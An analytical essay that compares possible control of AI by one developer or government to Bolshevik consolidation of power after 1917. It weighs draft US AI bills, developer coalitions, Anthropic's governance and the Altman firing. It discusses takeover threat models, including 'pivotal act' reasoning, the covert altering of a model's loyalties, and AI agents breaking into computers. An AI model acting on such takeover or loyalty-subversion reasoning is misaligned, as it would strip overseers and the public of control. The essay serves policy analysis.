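In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests first. Hashim feared that light rules would suit Anthropic and forestall anything stronger, whereas Sacks fears rules so heavy that only giant companies can bear them. A company could want either, so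 the charge of capture has to be checked against each provision.

The waiting period looks least like capture, because it most disadvantages whichever developer first has a much stronger model and gives the others a chance to catch up. The limits Amodei wants on distillation look more self-interested. Distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, is one way for competitors to close the gap with Anthropic. Amodei presents these limits as a way to keep China behind, but they would also protect his company's products.

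Supporters of open science have a different objection. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argued in late 2025, before any of these proposals, that the United States was losing its lead in AI research to China because its biggest developers kept their best ideas secret. He said American AI grew out of freely published work, such as the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. If he is right, rules meant to protect the United States could weaken it by favouring a few closed companies.

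A public letter supporting open models made a similar appeal shortly before the pacing letter. Its signers cited the long tradition of learning from and improving existing technology that had produced open-source software. Anthropic did not sign, and replied three days later that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It also repeated its warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

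Both things can be true, but a ban on open models could still come about indirectly. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, so a cautious regulator with the power to block releases might refuse to approve any powerful open model. Outside researchers would then have fewer strong models to examine and would depend more on what developers and their evaluators chose to reveal about the danger. But even people who generally want research published would have good reason to make an exception for an open model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because its release couldn't be undone.

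### Three bills and five tests

Congress has three main proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, only seven weeks after its first discussion draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

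The developers' campaign has evidently had some effect. The day after Amodei's September essay, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he was glad the biggest companies wanted regulation, and he praised the idea of independent monitors inside them.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. SAFE AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the strongest, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.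 It is also the only one that deals directly with the pace of development.

None of the proposals is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

The Bolshevik decrees suggest five questions to ask of any emergency power. The press decree, for example, had no fixed end date, let the government that issued it decide when the danger was over, and gave editors no court to appeal to.

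| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the power expire? | An emergency order is tied to the risk (July text) | Developers need approval in normal times too | Emergency orders are for a "serious and immediate danger" |
| Who decides that the danger has passed? | The Commerce Secretary, who must justify the order at a hearing (July text) | The regulator that grants approval | The Commerce Secretary |
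| Is there an independent judge? | Yes, the federal courts in Washington (July text) | Ordinary court review, with outside testers | Ordinary court review, with government testers |
| Does it bind its authors equally? | The largest developers have extra duties (July text) | It covers advanced models, whoever makes them | It covers frontier developers, but a cap on growth could favour the leaders |
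| May those restrained still organise and publish? | Yes | Yes, but not release a model without approval | Yes, but not release a blocked model |

"Ordinary court review" in the table refers to the general rule in American law that a company can normally challenge an agency's final decision in court, even if the statute doesn't mention court challenges.

FRONTIER's emergency power most resembles the press decree. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which describes the July text, an emergency order depends on whether the risk has passed. That sounds rather like the Bolsheviks' promise to repeal the decree. But a developer, unlike a Russian editor in 1917, could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Congress would also receive a copy of each order and, every six months, a report on how the power was used.

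MONITOR's approval requirement, by contrast, is a lasting general rule by Luxemburg's test, not an emergency measure. Nobody expects AI to become harmless again, so licensing may always be necessary. That isn't a fault in itself, because governments license medicines and aircraft permanently. But the requirement's supporters should defend it as permanent regulation and not rely on the emergency to get it passed.

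All three bills give the power to a department whose head the president can dismiss at will. This is a practical concern because a judge found that Pentagon officials had used a security power to punish Anthropic for criticising them. A precise definition of the emergency would help. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the SAFE AI proposal's phrase "serious and immediate danger" because it relies on judgement rather than measurement. An official who wanted to stop a particular company's model could probably find some evidence that met that standard.

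The timing of SAFE AI makes this worse, because the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force. Hashim and colleagues worry that this is too slow for the speed of AI. During those months, the Secretary could also halt a model before most of the system for judging models was in place. The Left SRs accepted a similar arrangement in 1917, when they let the Council of People's Commissars take urgent measures first and explain them later.

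Even so, passing one of these bills might limit the president's power more than passing none. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the approach the Trump administration already takes to new models. A company would probably find informal pressure harder to appeal than a written refusal under a statute. FRONTIER's July text went further and made its emergency section the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. It would not have stopped Hegseth, though, because he gave a different reason.

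The courts are a safeguard that the Bolsheviks' opponents lacked, but judges may be reluctant to overrule officials about a technology they cannot inspect. FRONTIER would send appeals to the D.C. Circuit, which accepted the Pentagon's view of Claude in September. Good outside evidence would make it easier for judges to disagree with the government. MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent testing organisations, which could supply evidence from neither the government nor the developer. SAFE AI's government evaluators might be harder for a company to influence, but they would be working for the government in any dispute between the two.

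The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) does fairly well on equal treatment. It requires outside assessments only for a "very large frontier developer", so the companies most able to lobby for the rules would also carry the heaviest burden.

The SAFE AI draft would let the government set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. Even if it applied equally to every developer, such a limit could keep today's leaders in place for as long as it lasted. Suppose one developer scores 100 on some measure of capability and another scores 80, and the law lets both improve by 5 per cent a month. After a year at that rate they would score about 180 and 144, so the second would still be at 80 per cent of the leader's level and could never legally catch up.

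A shared ceiling would not have this effect, because slower developers could still reach it. Altman and Brockman proposed something closer to that on the same day as Amodei's essay. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and they want developers to prove their safeguards before anyone crosses the next threshold.

As their sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the bills would stop a company from campaigning, suing or criticising the government. This is the clearest difference from the Russian decrees, which attacked newspapers and parties directly. The exception is the release of open models, which is both a commercial act and a form of publication.

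The states would also keep their own powers. As written in July, FRONTIER would have prevented states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic risks. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* says the bill would override new state laws on outside audits and incident reports but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI. By December, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling", and Amodei now says much the same about any federal law. A developer that gained control of the federal regulator would therefore still have to deal with California, where officials have recommended giving the state its own shutdown power.

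### A coalition of developers

The leading developers could also agree among themselves to slow down, with or without a law. The coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues suggests when such an agreement might hold. The illustration below uses invented numbers because nobody has measured how much power each developer has.

Suppose three developers have powers of 5, 4 and 3, which is a stable combination in the model. If the first grows to 8 while the others stay the same, it has more than half of the total power of 15 and can discard both. In practice, it might do this by outbidding them for chips or becoming the government's only partner.

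The turning point comes when the leader's power passes 7, the combined power of the other two. If the leader grew by 10 per cent a month and the others did not grow, its power would pass 7 in four months. If all three doubled their power, to 10, 8 and 6, the coalition would be as stable as before. A general slowdown therefore protects the weaker developers only if it also stops the leader from growing faster than they do.

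The result changes if a fourth developer arrives with a power of 2. The developers with 4, 3 and 2 then have 9 of the total of 14, and none of them outweighs the other two. In the model they expel the leader, because each then has a larger share of control. A newcomer with less than 1 would be too weak to make this possible, and the original three would expel it instead. On these numbers, the strongest developer has the most reason to keep newcomers small, and an expensive licence would be one way to do it. This doesn't show that any developer supports licensing for that reason.

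Binding law changes the model in two ways. Without it, the developers with 4 and 3 can't trust the leader's promise to wait 90 days before using a new AI model, since the leader gains by breaking it. If a regulator can check the promise and punish a breach, they can safely wait too. The law can also forbid expulsion. A company with most of the industry's power still can't legally seize a rival's computers, and competition law limits what a group of companies can do together to shut another out.

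But someone has to enforce the law, and if the government entered the model as another player with a power of 20, it would outweigh the three developers together and could expel them all. Courts, elections and the legislature normally prevent a government from doing this, but they protect the smaller developers only while the largest one does not control the officials who apply the law. In Kastner's story, OpenBrain comes to control those officials.

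## What carries over from a one-party state to an industry

A developer that controlled the officials who enforce the law would have some of the power the Bolsheviks had. Some critics already see a resemblance in what the people building AI believe about themselves.

In an online discussion among people who follow AI safety, one commenter said that AI researchers resemble Leninists in three ways. Both see themselves as a vanguard, a small group that understands where history is going and should lead everyone else there. Both promise a utopia, and both dismiss criticism because they think the outcome is inevitable. Another commenter objected that comparing a group to a bad one proves very little. If overruling people for their own good is wrong, the commenter argued, critics can say so directly, and governments, health charities and mothers also overrule people this way. A reply was that society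 accepts the authority of parents and governments but has never granted such authority to Leninists or AI researchers.

The objection is logically sound, but it doesn't settle whether the similarities are real. The comparison to a vanguard has the best evidence. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic called its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its filing to sell shares to the public. Yet unlike Lenin, who never asked the Mensheviks to inspect the Cheka, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei has also asked Congress to put outside evaluators inside his company and let the government stop its work.

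Belief in inevitability is less widespread. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* criticises a post by the company Mechanize for treating the course of technology as fixed, and argues that a civilisation better at acting together could choose which technologies to develop. The heads of the largest developers called for a slower pace in September 2026. They must partly agree with Kulveit, because the call would be pointless if nobody could change the pace. The promise of utopia is the least informative, because most political movements and many companies make one.

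*The Possessed Machines*, an anonymous essay from January 2026, draws on Dostoevsky's novel *Demons*, about a revolutionary cell in a provincial Russian town. One of the conspirators, Shigalyov, sets out to design a free society, but his reasoning leads him to unlimited despotism. The essayist sees the same reasoning in the idea of a "pivotal act", such as using a safe AI to prevent anyone else from developing AI. If AI could kill everyone, and each extra developer makes that more likely, it seems to follow that one developer should stop all the others. The essayist calls this conclusion "monstrous", because nobody could restrain the remaining developer.

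*Problems with "The Possessed Machines"* replies that calling a conclusion monstrous does not show which step in the argument is wrong. One reader defended the essay by pointing out that we know a proof that 1 equals 0 contains a mistake before we find it. That is fair, but here we can identify the doubtful step, which is the assumption that the group with the monopoly would use it only to prevent the disaster and would then give it up or share it. The Bolshevik record is evidence against relying on such an assumption, since Lenin's government never provided the free press it had promised.

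The essay is much weaker as testimony about AI developers. Its author claims to have worked for one but offers no proof, and had Claude rewrite the text, supposedly to disguise the style. *Problems with "The Possessed Machines"* also notes that an outsider who followed the public debate could have written the whole essay.

### What one case can show

A single historical case can show that something is possible. Bolshevik rule after 1917 shows that sincere revolutionaries can turn on their allies and that measures described as temporary may not end. The Mensheviks also found it harder to defend their seats once they had lost their newspapers. Outside researchers might likewise find it harder to challenge a developer's safety claims once they had lost access to its models.

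The Bolshevik case can't be used to estimate how likely an AI developer or coalition is to eliminate opposition to its control. People choose it for this comparison because they already know how it ended, and the Bolshevik record would look the same whether 2% or 50% of self-appointed vanguards went on to crush their rivals. An estimate would also need to include groups that held similar beliefs but behaved differently, such as Georgia's Mensheviks, and the many companies with confident founders and a grand mission, most of which failed or became ordinary businesses.

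A shared belief matters less than a group's ability to act on it. Many Russian revolutionaries thought they knew best, but only the Bolsheviks had the soldiers to act on that belief in the autumn of 1917.

### Force, law and the freedom to leave

The Bolsheviks had armed men before they took power, and they founded a political police within six weeks of doing so. An AI developer has security guards and may also have AI that can break into other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But an executive who ordered an attack on a competitor would be committing a crime in a country with a working police force.

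Companies have had armies before. The East India Company governed much of India with its own troops, but under a charter from the British Crown, which took over its army and territory in 1858.

The second difference is legal. The Council of People's Commissars issued the decrees that its own police enforced, and no court had authority over it. A developer can lobby for a law but can't pass one, and it often needs an official's consent to change its structure. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under the agreement, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety standards.

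Such conditions may not last. A critic told Fortune (2026) in June that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement, should the structure get in the way of selling shares to the public. Even so, OpenAI would have to ask, whereas the Bolsheviks needed nobody's permission to abandon the promise in the press decree.

Rivals in the AI industry can also leave a company and start another. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later its models were among the best in the world. A Menshevik whom the Bolsheviks had expelled from a soviet could keep quiet, go underground or emigrate, but he could not found another soviet with any authority.

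But this freedom has become more expensive. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Researchers who left a leading developer tomorrow could publish papers, join a competitor or build smaller models, but they would find it very hard to buy enough computing power to catch up, particularly if the leaders had already reserved most of the chips.

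Starting another company helps only people who want to build AI differently. Those who think nobody should yet build more powerful systems must rely on courts, elections and publicity, which the Bolsheviks took from their opponents.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The Bolsheviks depended on other people too, and the threat of a rail strike brought them into the coalition talks of November 1917. A developer depends even more on its staff, who can resign at any time and will readily find work elsewhere.

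On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. As directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company, they had the legal right to dismiss him. But more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and he was back four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

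OpenAI's staff won because they threatened to leave immediately and the directors could not replace them. Without its researchers, OpenAI would have had little left except some models and a large computing bill. A developer whose employees refused to help it crush its competitors would face the same problem, so the episode is some evidence that a chief executive could not simply order a takeover.

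But the employees used their power to protect Altman, the chief executive, from the people who were supposed to supervise him. Many staff admired him, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. Dependence on staff restrains a leader only when they disagree with him, and their support makes him harder to remove, much as the Petrograd garrison's support did for Lenin in 1917.

The crisis also shows that formal powers may have little practical force, since the board's opponents defeated it without having to change OpenAI's rules. Similarly, the rules that the Left SRs had obtained to restrain the Council of People's Commissars did little to restrain it.

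Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the board's decision to remove the chief executive to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The episode therefore does not show what happens when directors discover a serious danger. The board also explained itself badly, so employees had little reason to take its side. Directors who could show that a chief executive had secretly altered a model's loyalties might get a very different response.

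The right of OpenAI's safety committee to intervene is clearer than the evidence the board had in 2023, but it has an effect only if the committee uses it. Under OpenAI's procedures, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release unless the committee steps in. Many members of the foundation's board also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

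### Investors, chips and electricity

A developer needs a great deal of money and companies willing to sell it computing power. Anthropic (2026) completed its share offering on 20 November, having sold more than a billion shares at $83 each. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from this and a private sale to seven technology companies. Contracts worth $70.7 billion, about 60 per cent of that sum, fall due in the twelve months after September. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) had highlighted $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the October filing.

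Suppliers therefore have considerable power over a developer. Their contracts with Anthropic govern when it can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A few companies design and make most of the advanced chips, and data centres need huge amounts of electricity at publicly known locations. A government that wanted to stop a developer could start by restricting its chips or electricity, while the Bolsheviks' opponents had no comparable way to stop them.

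Whether suppliers would want to use their power is less clear. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers it financing to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November, so it would lose money in three ways if Anthropic failed. Google supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used its contracts to put pressure on Anthropic. Because suppliers have so much money at stake, most would probably be slow to do so except over an unpaid bill.

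### Who can remove Anthropic's leaders

Shareholders can usually replace a company's directors, and the directors can replace its chief executive. Anthropic has deliberately weakened its shareholders' power to replace directors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share, only one of which was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
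|---|---|---|
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including three of the seven directors |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The other 49.9% of that vote |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the other four directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
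| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The founders' majority hardly depends on how much they own. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Amodei's stake at about 2 per cent. Amazon and Google together had about 28 per cent after the offering but no general vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep the same say over the controlling vote.

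The founders can use the Class F vote only if a majority of those remaining agree. Four of the seven are therefore enough to control the general vote today, and two would be enough if only three were left. If no majority agrees, the Class F vote follows the split among Class A holders, so the public would decide.

The arrangement ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. This is a better sunset clause than the one in the press decree, because anyone can check how many founders remain, and nobody has to judge whether conditions are normal. But the founders largely choose when to leave, and the public can't make them leave sooner. Once the share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt to replace them.

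All of this is too common to show that the founders want to dominate anyone. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of share, according to Lichtenberg. It also has a respectable purpose, since investors who wanted faster profits might press a developer to release a model before it was safe. Anthropic's investors now can't force it to do that, but they also can't stop the founders from doing something reckless.

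That leaves the trust, whose four directors are a majority of the board. On paper it is a real check, and it could outlast the founders because its share has no end date. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. At the time of the filing, the trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty.

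It is harder to judge whether the trustees would act against the founders. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of its founders, sits on the board committee that the trustees must notify of new appointments. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the filing, the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can replace the people who supervise the chief executive, but they might learn of a problem late.

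Outsiders have had trouble establishing what limits the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that the agreement governing the trust was not public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a design in which a supermajority of stockholders could check the trustees, with the required share rising as the technology grew more powerful. Fortune reported in June 2026, before the new share classes existed, that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

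Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's rules formally allow something close to what happened at OpenAI, where the chief executive and the staff together defeated the board. The trust would then be stronger when the founders and employees were divided than when the whole company believed in what its leaders were doing.

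### What would close the gap

Two changes would give a developer much more of what the Bolsheviks had. Merging with the state would give it force and legal authority, and could happen with today's technology. Automation would make the developer less dependent on people, but would require further technical progress.

Developers are pursuing automation for commercial reasons. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves itself as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If the plan succeeds, employees will have less leverage over the company's leaders, who will have less to fear from a letter from 700 of them. The coup argument described earlier relies on this loss of leverage.

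Automation could sometimes favour a company's board over its chief executive. If AI systems had been doing most of OpenAI's work in November 2023, the directors could have dismissed Altman without fearing that the staff would leave. Whoever could give the systems orders would have prevailed, and that might have been the board, the chief executive or an engineer with the right passwords. In an automated company, the rules about who can instruct and retrain the AI would matter at least as much as voting rights.

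An automated developer would still need chips, electricity and buildings, and police could enter the buildings. It would be much less vulnerable if it controlled the police, or if it commanded robots that could resist them. Automation alone would therefore reduce a developer's dependence on other people but not end it, at least until AI can replace soldiers and factory workers as well as programmers.

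A developer that merged with the state would gain the remaining powers of a one-party state faster. Officials could shut down a competitor, seize its computers or forbid its staff to publish, and they would already have people to enforce these orders. But they would still depend on those people, as the leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup did. A state with a largely automated army and economy would have the Bolsheviks' powers without that dependence.

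### Three forms of control

People who worry about "one developer in control" can mean different arrangements, and the Bolshevik comparison fits some better than others.

| | A company acting alone | A company with government backing | A government that takes over the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force against rivals | None that is legal | The state's, while officials cooperate | The state's own |
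| Power over the law | It can lobby | Officials may write rules that suit it | The government proposes and enforces the rules |
| What rivals can do | Compete, sue, publish | Sue, or look for their own backers | Sue, or move abroad |
| Whom it depends on | Staff, investors and suppliers | The same people, and its backers | Staff, soldiers and officials, until AI replaces them |
| Who can remove its leaders | Its directors | Its directors, or in practice its backers | Voters, legislators and courts, if they still have the power |

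A company acting alone resembles 1917 least. It might bankrupt its rivals by taking their customers, hiring their researchers and buying the chips they need. That would be a serious concentration of economic power, but the rivals' founders would not be in prison, and a government could still break the company up. The comparison with 1917 becomes closer only if the company's AI becomes so much stronger than everyone else's that the state can no longer enforce the law against it.

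Government backing makes a company more dangerous to its competitors but also less secure. The developer has the technology, but the government has the soldiers, so the developer is in something like the position of the Left SRs in 1918 or Makhno in 1920, safe only while a stronger partner needs it. Anthropic went from military supplier to designated security risk within a few days. A developer that used officials against its rivals would also show those officials how to use the same powers against it. The exception is a company that gains control of its backers, as OpenBrain does in Kastner's story. Such a company would have taken over a state from outside, broadly as the Bolsheviks did at the start.

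A government that took over the AI companies would most resemble the Bolsheviks in its power to suppress rivals. It would control the police, the law and the strongest AI, and could treat a competing project as a threat to the country. It might have good reasons for the takeover, such as preventing theft of the models or stopping a reckless race. An elected government would also have a far better claim to such power than the Bolsheviks had after they lost the Constituent Assembly election. It would closely resemble them only if it also stopped the courts from overruling it or the voters from replacing it.

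A government that nationalised the AI developers would start from a stronger position than Lenin's. The Bolsheviks had to build a loyal army and police, whereas a modern government would already have an army and police and could use the companies' AI to make them more obedient. A president who then refused to leave office would not need to tolerate opponents in return for their military help, as the Bolsheviks had.
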